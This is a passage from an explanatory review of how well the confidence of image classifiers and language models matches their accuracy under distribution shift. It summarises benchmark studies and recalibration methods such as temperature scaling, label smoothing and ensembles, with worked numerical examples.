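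Hekler and colleagues then tested all six on 95 versions of ImageNet, covering 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Accuracy fell for every model. The ECE of the established models rose steadily with severity, as expected from the 2019 benchmark, but the ECE of the newer models fell.

The same split between newer and established models appeared on ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 newer photographs collected with the original ImageNet procedure. ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the established ones. ImageNet-V2 is a more natural test than blur or noise, and the shift is plausibly covariate shift if the annotators applied the labels in the same way as before.

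ImageNet-A, a harder test, contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that its makers chose because ResNet-50 models misclassified them. The established models became much worse calibrated on it, while the newer ones stayed roughly stable and ConvNeXt improved slightly. But ImageNet-A is not pure covariate shift, because the selection depends on the label as well as the picture. Suppose a blurry photograph is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, and ResNet-50 calls it a cat. It enters the collection only if it shows a dog, so for such photographs p(y|x) for the label "dog" changes from 0.5 to 1.

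Pretraining on more images may explain part of the difference between the two groups of models, but probably not all of it. The three newer models were pretrained on a much larger version of ImageNet with many more categories, but so was the Vision Transformer, and its ECE still rose under shift. Hekler and colleagues didn't try to separate the effects of architecture, pretraining data and training technique, which would require training many large models. Pretraining seems to help in combination with other methods. Roschewitz and colleagues got their best overall calibration from ensembles of classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models, which are large models pretrained for general use.

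### Why a shift can improve calibration

ECE does not show the direction of an error. Call the average confidence minus the accuracy the gap, so that an overconfident model has a positive gap. If a shift lowers accuracy by a and average confidence by c, then

new gap = old gap + (a − c)

In most of these image experiments, accuracy falls by more than confidence, so a − c is positive and the model moves towards overconfidence. This worsens calibration if the model was already overconfident. If it was underconfident, the gap between its confidence and accuracy first shrinks, and it becomes overconfident only if the shift is large enough. Hekler and colleagues explain their results the same way.

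The table covers three hypothetical models that start with gaps of −0.09, 0.04 and zero. The third has no gap because an engineer has fitted a temperature on familiar data. Each model is assumed to err in the same direction at all confidence levels, so its ECE equals the size of its gap.

| Rise in the gap due to the shift | ECE, underconfident at first | ECE, overconfident at first | ECE, temperature-scaled |
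|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Temperature scaling reduces the overconfident model's ECE in every row, but it reduces the underconfident model's ECE only when the shift is small. If a model starts with a gap of −u and the shift adds d, its ECE is |d − u| without temperature scaling and d with it. Temperature scaling therefore increases ECE once d exceeds u/2, which is 0.045 in this example.

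EVA shows this pattern. Compared with the unadjusted model, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5. Three more flexible recalibration methods also worsened EVA's calibration at these severities. Recalibration raised its ECE on ImageNet-V2 too, even though that shift is much milder. For ConvNeXt, recalibration improved calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A. For ResNet-50 and the Vision Transformer, it helped on both sets, though less on ImageNet-A.

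Underconfidence in a model is still worth correcting before any shift occurs. It makes the stated probabilities wrong on familiar data, and because it is a fixed margin, it cancels the overconfidence caused by a shift of only one particular size.

Apart from this margin, the newer models' gaps also rose less than those of the established models under the same shift. After recalibration, the newer models still had lower ECE, even under severe shift.

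### Medical and satellite images

Most of this evidence comes from web photographs, which resemble the models' pretraining images. Hekler and colleagues therefore fine-tuned four of the models (ResNet, the Vision Transformer, ConvNeXt and BEiT) on four sets of medical images: breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans. The sets ranged in size from 780 to more than 109,000 images. On all four sets, the two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers.

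The researchers then damaged the skin images in 15 ways, including some that occur in clinics, such as black corners and characters printed on the picture. ECE rose along with the error rate for every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, which had become better calibrated under shift on ImageNet. ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE. Hekler and colleagues conclude that the stability on ImageNet came from training, particularly on large numbers of similar images, rather than from the architecture. Fine-tuning may also have removed some of the initial underconfidence, leaving less of it to offset the drop in accuracy under shift.

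Calibration degraded far more in the satellite models in *Beyond Accuracy*, a study from August 2026. The study compared 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Some had trained on satellite or aerial images and most of the others on ordinary photographs. The study kept each encoder fixed and trained only a simple linear classifier on its output, a common way to use such models.

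On clean images from four classification datasets, average accuracy was 84% and average ECE was between 0.03 and 0.04. Adding synthetic corruption at the middle of five severity levels reduced average accuracy to 66% with motion blur, 34% with cloud and 15% with sensor noise. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy was 15% and the ECE of the 16 encoders ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. An overconfident model with an ECE of 0.82 must have an average confidence of at least 82%. Nearly all the calibration errors were toward overconfidence.

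The paper treats these changes as covariate shift insofar as the label can still be recovered from the image. That is reasonable for light cloud and blur, where accuracy held up fairly well, but doubtful for the heaviest cloud, which covers the whole image, and for the strongest noise, under which average accuracy was 8%. The models are miscalibrated in either case, because they remained confident even when an image no longer showed what was on the ground.

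The ranking of encoders by calibration on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking under medium cloud, with a Kendall's τ of 0.07 (1 means identical order and around 0 means no relation). The rankings under medium and heavy cloud were much more similar, with a τ of 0.72. An engineer choosing an encoder that will be well calibrated under shift would therefore learn much more from a test on moderately damaged images than from the usual test on clean ones.

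Encoders trained on satellite images were more overconfident under shift than those trained on ordinary photographs. On the two datasets where all encoders received the same colour images, the satellite encoders had an average ECE of 0.44 under medium cloud, compared with 0.25 for the photograph encoders, although the two groups had been equal on clean images. The authors suggest that the satellite encoders respond too little to damage. Their internal representations of clean and damaged images were more alike, so the classifier on top received almost the same numbers for a damaged image as for a clean one and stayed confident.

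This explanation rests on correlations, and one satellite encoder, Panopticon, is a counterexample. Its representations also changed little, yet it was the least overconfident of all by the paper's measure of confident errors. The groups also differed in architecture, size and training technique. Ordinary image models often train on blurred and recoloured pictures, which may have prepared them for these tests.

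None of the three remedies tested restored calibration. Temperature scaling barely changed the satellite encoders' ECE under medium cloud, which was 0.403 with it and 0.400 without. The encoders were already well calibrated on clean images, so a temperature fitted on those images had little to correct. Averaging five linear classifiers helped somewhat under medium cloud, but it raised the ECE of one encoder, Prithvi, by 0.027 under the heaviest cloud. All five classifiers shared one encoder, so this was a narrower test of ensembles than the 2019 test.

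The third remedy was a Gaussian process, which replaces the single linear classifier with a distribution over many possible functions. It roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but raised the ECE on clean images from about 0.036 to 0.108. A classifier that is less confident everywhere would show the same pattern, for the reason given with the hypothetical table above.

### New varieties of familiar objects

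Blur and cloud visibly degrade an image, which gives a network some chance to become less confident. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, studied a shift in which the images look normal. They trained classifiers to recognise broad categories from only some of the varieties in each, then tested them on the others. For instance, a classifier might learn "vehicle" from aeroplanes and cars, then have to classify a ship.

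Their largest test used 25 broad categories from ImageNet, with 383 varieties in training and 3,872 new ones for testing. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 91.0% of images of known varieties and 60.7% of images of new ones. Its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%, so its ECE rose from 0.025 to 0.217. Across four datasets and five architectures, accuracy fell by 7 to 40 percentage points and confidence by 2 to 16. The smallest losses were on a dataset of plants and animals with thousands of species in training.

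Su and colleagues then tested whether confidence falls further when the same loss of accuracy comes from image corruption. They applied 15 kinds of corruption to images of the known varieties and, for each kind, found the severity that reduced accuracy as much as the new varieties did. Averaged over the four datasets, corruption lowered confidence by 17.3 points, compared with 9.9 for the new varieties. On the 25 ImageNet categories, the figures were 18.6 and 10.8. Accuracy there fell by about 30 points in each case, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew by roughly 12 points with corruption and 20 with new varieties. This suggests that tests with corrupted images may understate how overconfident a network becomes when images show something new.

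A temperature fitted on known varieties reduced the ECE on new ones from 0.217 to 0.178 for the ImageNet categories, and from 0.193 to 0.083 for the plants and animals. The ECE on new varieties was still higher than on known ones in every dataset. A temperature fitted on the new varieties closed most of this gap, but fitting it requires labelled examples of those varieties.

Categories with few varieties in the training data became very overconfident on new varieties, while dogs, with 117 varieties in training, stayed well calibrated on new breeds. Su and colleagues tested this effect by changing only the number of varieties and keeping the number of images per category constant. Going from one variety to four reduced the rise in ECE from 31 points to 23. Using an encoder pretrained on ImageNet also reduced the rise, from 19.2 points to 12.8 on the 25 categories.

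Su and colleagues say that this shift does not fit neatly into either of the usual classes, because the content of the image changes while the label stays within the known categories. It can count as covariate shift under the definition used here, since a ship is a vehicle whether or not the training set contains ships. But weighting could not correct for it, because the training data don't cover the test inputs, as with the children who were new to the clinic.

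### Language models on hard and easy questions

Developers rarely publish the exact mix of text a language model learned from, so researchers usually compare its calibration on different sets of questions. Confidence in these studies is often a number the model writes in its answer instead of a softmax probability. Softmax probabilities are hard to interpret when a model reasons before answering. Once it has written that the answer must be C, the probability that the next letter is C is close to 1, which is only weak evidence that C is right.

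In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to state their confidence on six sets of questions. On average the models were 88% confident and 79% correct. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they were right 58.6% of the time. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were much easier for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

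Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. A common explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so changes less than accuracy does. When questions get harder, accuracy falls further than confidence and overconfidence grows, as it did in the image classifiers. When questions get easier, accuracy rises further than confidence, which leads to underconfidence.

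Question sets differ in many ways besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed a test in which only difficulty changes. Each model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and gives the probability that the guess is right to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables give the true probability for any guess. The models' average confidence for the one-year range was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

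This test, called LifeEval, gives an unusually clean example of covariate shift. The life tables stay the same however often each kind of question occurs, so p(y|x) cannot change. Suppose that a share h of the questions uses the one-year range and the rest use the 20-year range. The average gap, in percentage points, is

24.6h − 11.5(1 − h) = 36.1h − 11.5

At h = 0.32, average confidence roughly matches accuracy. If half the questions are hard, the models are overconfident by 6.6 points, and if a tenth are, they are underconfident by 7.9. The models would look well calibrated at h = 0.32 from the averages alone, but not from ECE, because the errors at the two confidence levels do not cancel in ECE. If every answer had the average confidence for its range, ECE would be about 0.16.

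The models differed greatly in how much their confidence fell as difficulty rose. Michael and colleagues measured difficulty as one minus the best possible guess's probability of success, and calculated the slope of overconfidence against difficulty. Because most of the models' guesses were close to the best possible, a slope near 1 means that confidence hardly falls as difficulty rises, and a slope of 0 means that it falls by as much as difficulty rises. The table shows the slopes for two individual models and the averages for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the six ordinary chat models.

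| | Probability of success | Mean confidence | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 0.996 |
| Chat models, average | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 0.732 |
| Reasoning models, average | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 0.168 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.053 |

The two groups made almost equally good guesses, so the difference in ECE comes almost entirely from their confidence. The slope indicates how much a change in the mix of questions could worsen a model's calibration. If the questions became 10 points harder on average, Claude Haiku 3 would become about 10 points more overconfident, and DeepSeek-R1 only half a point.

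These results are encouraging for reasoning models, but LifeEval makes difficulty easy to notice. A question that asks for a guess to within one year is clearly harder than one that allows 20 years. A logic puzzle may contain a trap that the model doesn't detect, so it has no cue to lower its confidence. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to newer ones.

The other question sets mix different kinds of shift. Moving from science trivia to logic puzzles is covariate shift, because a puzzle has the same correct answer whichever set it belongs to, but the two overlap so little that results on one are weak evidence about the other. In one set, the models estimate how likely ready-made answers are to be correct, and about half of those answers are deliberately false. The researchers choose the proportion of true answers, and changing it would be label shift.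 The models were overconfident on this set as well.

### Language models in other languages

Translating a mathematics problem does not change its answer, so a change of language can also be covariate shift. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) consider a mathematics tutor that runs on a pupil's device in several languages and must decide when to refer a question to a teacher. Marked answers may not be available in every language, so they replace correctness with self-consistency, the probability that a second, independent answer to the same question agrees with the first.

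Estimating how often a model's answers to a single question agree takes many answers. Zollo and colleagues instead generate two answers to each of many unlabelled questions and record only whether they agree. They then fit a curve that maps the model's original score to the average agreement rate at that score. At deployment, the model answers once and the curve converts its score into a confidence. They tested nine reasoning models on five tasks, including mathematics in eight languages such as English, Arabic and Indonesian, and found the method substantially improved calibration.

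Let C be the stated confidence, S the self-consistency of the answer, and Z a variable that is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The calibration error at confidence C then has two parts:

|E[Z | C] − C| ≤ |E[S | C] − C| + |E[Z − S | C]|

The first term is the error in predicting agreement. Zollo and colleagues prove that its average shrinks as the number of unlabelled questions grows, if they come from the same distribution as the deployment questions. The second term is the difference between agreeing and being right, which can't be measured from unlabelled data, however much there is.

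A new language can widen both the gap between confidence and agreement and the gap between agreement and accuracy. Suppose that English answers with confidence 0.8 agree with a second answer 80% of the time and are correct 80% of the time. In Arabic, the model might consistently misread a common phrase, so that answers with confidence 0.8 still agree 80% of the time but are correct only 60% of the time. The first gap is then zero and the second is 0.2. If agreement also fell, unlabelled Arabic questions would be enough to correct the first gap, but someone would have to mark the answers to measure the second.

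The main experiments used random splits, so the calibration and test data had the same mix of languages. The results show that the method works for that mix, but not that it works in each language separately. Zollo and colleagues also ran tests in which the unlabelled training questions differed from those at deployment. They report that learning a new score from agreement made the confidence estimates more robust than only rescaling the model's token probabilities did.

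## Recalibration without data from the shifted distribution

Developers often have to calibrate a classifier before any shift happens, using only data from the training distribution. Experiments by Ovadia and colleagues and by Hekler and colleagues showed that a temperature fitted on such data usually leaves the classifier overconfident after a shift. Researchers have tried to reduce this overconfidence by making the calibration set harder, by giving each input its own temperature, and by training networks to be less confident. Many of these methods reduce calibration error on shifted data, but part of the gain often comes from lowering confidence everywhere, which makes the classifier underconfident on data from the training distribution.

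### Why one temperature fails

For example, a two-class network whose logits differ by 4 on every input always has a confidence of 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.98. If it is right 90% of the time on the calibration set, the log loss is lowest when confidence is also 0.9, which requires a logit gap of ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 and therefore a temperature of T = 4/2.20 ≈ 1.82. If a shift then reduces accuracy to 60% but the logits still differ by 4, the right gap is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 and the right T is about 9.9. With T = 1.82, confidence stays at 0.9 and the network is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

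The best T therefore depends on how often the network is wrong. Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, define a dataset's difficulty as the number of wrong predictions divided by the number of right ones. On their ImageNet calibration set, a ResNet-152 had a difficulty of 0.27, so it was right 79% of the time. They selected images from this set to make easier and harder calibration sets, fitted a temperature on each, and tested each temperature on ordinary images. Calibration was good when the calibration set's difficulty was close to 0.27 and poorer when it was very different. Their method adjusts to the difficulty of the test set, but it needs unlabelled test inputs.

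Adding shifted examples to the calibration set doesn't solve the problem. If half the examples in the two-class case were familiar and half were shifted, overall accuracy would be 75% and the fitted temperature T would be 3.64. Every prediction would have confidence 0.75, which is 15 points too low for familiar inputs and 15 points too high for shifted ones. ECE on the mixture would be zero, because both groups have the same confidence and their errors cancel.

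Log loss can hide the failure too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, temperature scaling made ECE worse on cloudy satellite images at the fourth and fifth of five severity levels, but still improved log loss at the fifth.

### Calibrating on noisy images

Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2021), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, make the calibration set harder by adding noise to its images. For each image, they choose one of ten noise levels at random, draw the size of the change from a normal distribution with that level as its variance, and choose a random direction. They set the levels so the network's accuracy falls in ten equal steps from its normal value to chance. They then fit an ordinary recalibration method to the noisy images and their original labels.

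They tried this with temperature scaling and with isotonic regression, which fits a curve from the network's scores to observed frequencies and requires only that the curve never decreases. The table shows ECE averaged over several kinds and degrees of distortion, such as rotation and zoom for CIFAR-10, and blur, fog and compression for ImageNet.

| Network | Unadjusted | Temperature, ordinary images | Temperature, noisy images | Isotonic, ordinary images | Isotonic, noisy images |
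|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 0.323 | 0.158 | 0.053 | 0.176 | 0.049 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.130 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.142 | 0.037 |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.093 | 0.122 | 0.029 |
| EfficientNet-B7, ImageNet | 0.092 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 0.132 | 0.049 |

The noisy images improved isotonic regression for all 11 networks in the experiment. They improved temperature scaling for nine, but doubled its error for VGG19 on ImageNet.

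On undistorted images, temperature scaling fitted to noisy images left the classifier about as badly calibrated as no recalibration, while isotonic regression stayed close to the standard methods. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues suggest that a single temperature is not flexible enough to suit every degree of distortion. Isotonic regression can cut low confidences sharply and leave high ones almost unchanged. This helps if distorted images already get lower confidence than clean ones, but no recalibration curve can separate a distorted image from a clean one if both get a confidence of 0.98.

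Choosing the noise levels also means guessing how severe the future shift will be. A network that is right on 76% of ordinary ImageNet photographs would be right on only about 38% of a calibration set whose noise levels spread its accuracy evenly between normal and chance. If the real shift is mild, a temperature fitted on that set will make the network underconfident. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023) objected in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios* that perturbing images in a particular way makes a strong assumption about the coming shift, which may not hold.

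### A temperature for each input

Their alternative, density-aware calibration, raises the temperature for inputs that lie far from the training data. The network turns an image into a list of features at each layer. At several layers, the method measures the distance sₗ from the new image's features to those of its k-th nearest training image, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10, for example. The temperature is a weighted sum of these distances:

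S(x) = w₀ + Σₗ wₗ sₗ

The weights wₗ cannot be negative, so a greater distance never raises confidence. The developer chooses them to minimise the Brier score on ordinary held-out images, and can then apply temperature scaling or another method to the rescaled logits. Suppose there is one layer, with w₀ = 0.5 and w₁ = 4. An image at distance 0.3 gets a temperature of 1.7, and one at distance 0.9 gets 4.1. A logit gap of 4 then gives confidences of 0.91 and 0.73.

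Tomani, Waseda and colleagues averaged ECE over clean images and five severities of corruption. Adding the method to temperature scaling reduced ECE from 0.115 to 0.065 for a VGG16 on CIFAR-100, and from 0.066 to 0.048 for a DenseNet-169 on ImageNet. It made almost no difference for a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100 (0.088 in both cases). For a Vision Transformer, temperature scaling alone raised ECE from 0.038 to 0.042, and adding the method only brought it back to 0.038. Calibration on clean images stayed about the same or improved slightly in most cases.

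Although the method is described as free of assumptions about the shift, its weights come from ordinary images, so it assumes that the relation between distance and error in those images also holds at larger distances. It also needs the features to change when the input does. The satellite encoders in *Beyond Accuracy* produced similar features for clean and damaged images, so the distances might have risen too little to help.

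Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, use a quantity called the energy of the logits:

F(z) = −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

For the logits (2, 1, 0), the energy is −2.41. Adding 5 to all three leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy to −7.41, so energy reflects the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. In experiments, energy tended to rise as corruption increased and accuracy fell.

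The method first fits an ordinary temperature T₀. It then fits one normal distribution to the energies of correct predictions and another to those of wrong ones. The wrong group includes a small set of unrelated images, such as textures, which belong to none of the classes. If P_c and P_w are the two densities, the temperature for an input is

T(x) = T₀ − θ₁ P_c(F) + θ₂ P_w(F)

The parameters θ₁ and θ₂ minimise the squared error on the combined images. An energy typical of wrong predictions raises the temperature, and one typical of correct predictions lowers it. An energy far from both groups has almost no effect, because both densities are close to zero there. A very unusual input can therefore get the ordinary temperature.

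For a DenseNet-201 on CIFAR-100, average ECE over clean and corrupted images was 0.228 without recalibration, 0.112 with temperature scaling and 0.059 with the energy method, which used 5,000 ordinary and 400 unrelated images. The gain was much smaller on ImageNet, where the corresponding values were 0.070, 0.055 and 0.049. Combining the energy method with density-aware calibration improved calibration on corrupted CIFAR-100 images but worsened it on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. Only the energy method learned from unrelated images in these comparisons, so it is unclear whether the gain came from the energy or from the images.

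Newer methods choose the temperature from other properties of the output. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) uses the gap between the two highest logits and reports better results than a single temperature on corrupted photographs and sketches. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses the rank of an input's confidence and argues that most covariate shifts roughly preserve the order of confidences. But a shift that preserves the order can still reduce accuracy at every rank, and a method that uses only the ranks would not detect the drop.

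### Training networks to be less confident

Three common changes to the loss weaken a network's incentive to keep raising its confidence on training examples that it already classifies correctly.

Label smoothing replaces the label, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, with a mixture:

ỹₖ = (1 − λ) yₖ + λ/K

where K is the number of classes. With two classes and λ = 0.05, the targets are 0.975 and 0.025. The loss is then lowest at a logit gap of ln(0.975/0.025) ≈ 3.7, and a wider gap increases it.

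Entropy regularisation rewards spread-out predictions by subtracting a multiple of their entropy H(p) from the log loss:

L = −ln p_y − α H(p)

where p_y is the probability of the true class. With two classes and α = 0.1, the loss on an example is lowest at a gap of about 10. This sets a limit, but a much looser one.

Focal loss reduces the weight of examples that the network already classifies confidently:

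L = −(1 − p_y)^γ ln p_y

With γ = 3, the loss is 0.087 at p_y = 0.5 and about 0.0001 at p_y = 0.9, so raising p_y from 0.9 to 0.99 barely reduces the loss.

Unlike log loss, the modified losses are not proper scoring rules, so even a perfect learner can state the wrong probabilities. If the true probability of a class is 0.9, a perfect learner trained with label smoothing at λ = 0.05 would state 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.025 = 0.88. Like the newer image classifiers, the network starts out slightly underconfident, which helps only if a shift follows. But real networks often overfit their training labels, so some smoothing can also improve calibration on familiar data.

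### Eight tasks with natural shifts

The methods above mostly succeeded on artificially corrupted images. Roschewitz and colleagues tested them on shifts that occur in practice. They trained 420 models and compared five training losses and ten ways of recalibrating after training. They used one fixed strength for each loss, since tuning it for a shift would require shifted data.

| Task | Classes | Familiar data | Shifted data |
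|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 17 | Some varieties of animal | Other varieties |
| Entity30 | 30 | Some varieties of object and animal | Other varieties |
| Wildlife cameras | 182 | Some locations | Other locations |
| DomainNet | 345 | Photographs | Paintings, sketches and other drawings |
| Breast density | 4 | One type of mammography scanner | Other scanners |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | One collection | Another collection |
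| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | American images | Indian and French images |
| Tissue slides | 2 | Three hospitals | Two other hospitals, with different staining |

Class frequencies also change in four of the tasks (wildlife, DomainNet, chest X-rays and eye disease), so these are not pure covariate shift.

To find out why the energy method worked, Roschewitz and colleagues tested the other recalibration methods with the same unrelated images. They added texture photographs to the calibration set, equal to about 10% of its size, labelled each one 1/K for each of the K classes, and fitted each method as usual. For single models, this was the most effective way to improve calibration under shift on all eight tasks, by both ECE and Brier score. Temperature scaling with texture images did at least as well as the energy method. When all the methods used the images, the differences between them were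 no longer statistically significant, so the gain came mainly from the images.

Temperature scaling fits only one number, T, so pictures of textures can have improved the calibration of a mammogram classifier only by changing T. In the two-class example, suppose the calibration set has 1,000 predictions, of which 900 are right, and 100 unrelated images with the same logit gap of 4 are added. Each unrelated image counts as half right, so the best confidence falls from 0.9 to 950/1,100 ≈ 0.86, and T rises from 1.82 to 2.17. On the shifted data, where accuracy is 60%, overconfidence falls from 30 points to 26, but on familiar data the network is now underconfident by almost 4 points.

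This would explain why the pictures do not have to resemble the task, and why using them can involve a trade-off between calibration on shifted data and on familiar data. Roschewitz and colleagues found this trade-off on five of the eight tasks, and it was most striking for methods that used unrelated images. The best number of images varied between tasks, but for most methods, no other amount the researchers tried was better than about 10% on both kinds of data.

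The trade-off may be avoidable. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) describes a training method designed for unknown shifts that gave a ResNet-50 an ECE of 0.0065 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.0416 for standard training and 0.0114 after temperature scaling.

Density-aware calibration had mixed results on natural shifts. It helped substantially on mammograms, made some methods worse on tissue slides, and had little effect on Living17, Entity30 and chest X-rays. Its earlier results on corrupted photographs were more favourable.

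Among the training losses, a combination of label smoothing and entropy regularisation worked best without recalibration. It had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and half the ECE of ordinary training on Living17 and Entity30. Neither technique was as consistent alone. But after recalibration, no loss was consistently better than ordinary log loss, so a developer who plans to recalibrate has little reason to change the loss.

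Fine-tuning a foundation model improved calibration under shift, whichever recalibration method was used afterwards. The improvement seems to come from pretraining rather than size. A pretrained Vision Transformer was better calibrated than one of the same size trained from scratch, and larger models trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated. Unrelated images still improved the calibration of the fine-tuned models.

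### Why unrelated images can harm ensembles

The result reversed when Roschewitz and colleagues averaged the probabilities of three models. Using unrelated images then often worsened calibration under shift, for example on mammograms, eye images and tissue slides, and worsened it even more on unshifted data.

This is probably because averaging already lowers confidence wherever the models disagree. If three models give a class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.63. Since models tend to disagree more on shifted inputs, averaging lowers confidence most where it is most likely to be too high. Unrelated images lower confidence on familiar inputs too, and the two reductions together can leave it too low.

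For ensembles, fitting a temperature for each model before averaging gave lower ECE on shifted data, while fitting one temperature to the averaged probabilities usually gave lower ECE on familiar data. A temperature fitted on familiar data after averaging can undo some of the reduction in confidence that averaging produces. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore recommend scaling each model before averaging, without using unrelated images. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models scaled this way had the best calibration overall.

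### Training methods from October 2026

Two papers from October 2026 try to build calibration into training. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, observed that networks are often best calibrated early on, and that later training adds a little accuracy and a lot of confidence. A ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 had its lowest validation ECE at epoch 60 of 200. Their method, EUA-Cal, saves a copy of the early network and then trains with the loss

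L = log loss + α D(p_early ‖ p) + β D(q ‖ p)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and p_early is the saved early network's prediction for the same example. The probabilities q depend on how close the example's early features are to the average features of each class. If the early network had low confidence on an example, the two extra terms penalize the final network for very high confidence on it.

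Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of easy science questions, and tested it on other sets. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE).

| Test questions | Ordinary fine-tuning | Label smoothing | Focal loss | EUA-Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (familiar) | 0.065 | 0.038 | 0.043 | 0.017 |
| SciQ | 0.067 | 0.050 | 0.055 | 0.025 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.183 | 0.187 | 0.163 | 0.093 |
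| CommonsenseQA | 0.254 | 0.218 | 0.195 | 0.125 |

EUA-Cal roughly halved the calibration error on the two hardest sets without increasing it on familiar questions. But its ECE on CommonsenseQA was still seven times that on familiar questions, and its accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 77.6%, compared with 79.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison included other training methods but not temperature scaling, with or without unrelated data. Recalibration removed the differences between losses in the eight-task study, so it might also remove some of EUA-Cal's advantage.

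In *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) train the network and its calibrator together on the same data, but update the calibrator more slowly. In the simplest version, the calibrator is the network's last layer. On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, this version reached a log loss of 1.08, compared with 1.58 for label smoothing. On corrupted images, label smoothing did better, with a log loss of 2.54 compared with 2.88 for the new method. On CIFAR-10, the new method and temperature scaling both had a log loss of 0.38 on ordinary images, but on corrupted images the new method had 1.57 and temperature scaling had 1.19.

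Log loss also reflects accuracy, and on CIFAR-100 accuracy fell further for the new method than for label smoothing. Even so, a developer who chose between these methods on familiar data would have picked the one that did worse under shift. Kalampalikis and colleagues acknowledge that robustness to shift is distinct from calibration on familiar data and leave improvements to future work.

### What a method can promise before the shift

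Suppose a group of inputs all receive the same confidence c, and accuracy on them could be anywhere from a to b, depending on the shift. The worst-case calibration error is smallest when c is the midpoint of a and b, where it equals (b − a)/2. In the two-class example, accuracy could be 60% or 90%, so a confidence of 0.75 guarantees an error of at most 15 points, and any other fixed confidence could be off by more.

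Distance and energy can improve on this limit only by separating inputs on which the classifier's accuracy differs, and they may not do so when new inputs look normal. Su and colleagues tested distance, energy and confidence as ways to detect images of new varieties of familiar objects, and found that these signals detected them only weakly. A temperature that depends on such a signal would hardly change for most of these images. Multicalibration gives a formal guarantee without test data, but only for shifts whose density ratios the developer included in advance.

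Guarding against the worst case is not always the best choice either. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the shift to 60% accuracy happens. Keeping confidence at 0.9 gives an expected ECE of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, while the cautious 0.75 gives 0.15 whether or not the shift happens. The confidence that minimizes the expected Brier score is the average accuracy, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. The right amount of caution depends on how likely the shift is and how harmful each kind of error is, neither of which can be determined from the training data.

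## Averaging over several models

An engineer who doesn't know how severe a shift will be can train several networks and average their probabilities. The average has low confidence where the networks disagree, so it can become less confident on unfamiliar inputs without anyone choosing a temperature for them. Averaging doesn't correct mistakes that all the networks share. Bayesian inference, the most principled way to average, can do much worse under covariate shift than a single ordinary network.

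### How disagreement lowers confidence

Suppose three networks classify an image as A or B, and their probabilities for A are 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01. Each network is 99% confident in its prediction, but the average probability for A is about 0.66. If all three make the same mistake and give the wrong class a probability of 0.99, the average for that class is also 0.99.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, split an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. They measure the uncertainty of a prediction by U = 1 − Σₖ pₖ², which is zero when one class has all the probability. For any set of networks,

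U(average prediction) = average U of the networks + V

where V is the variance of the networks' probabilities, summed over the classes. In the example, each network has a U of 0.020 and V is 0.427, so almost all of the ensemble's 0.447 comes from disagreement.

V is also the amount by which averaging improves the Brier score. If A is correct, the three networks have an average Brier score of 0.654 and the ensemble has 0.227. If B is correct, the scores are 1.307 and 0.880. The difference is 0.427 in both cases. An ensemble's Brier score is therefore never worse than the average of its members' scores, though its best member may score better.

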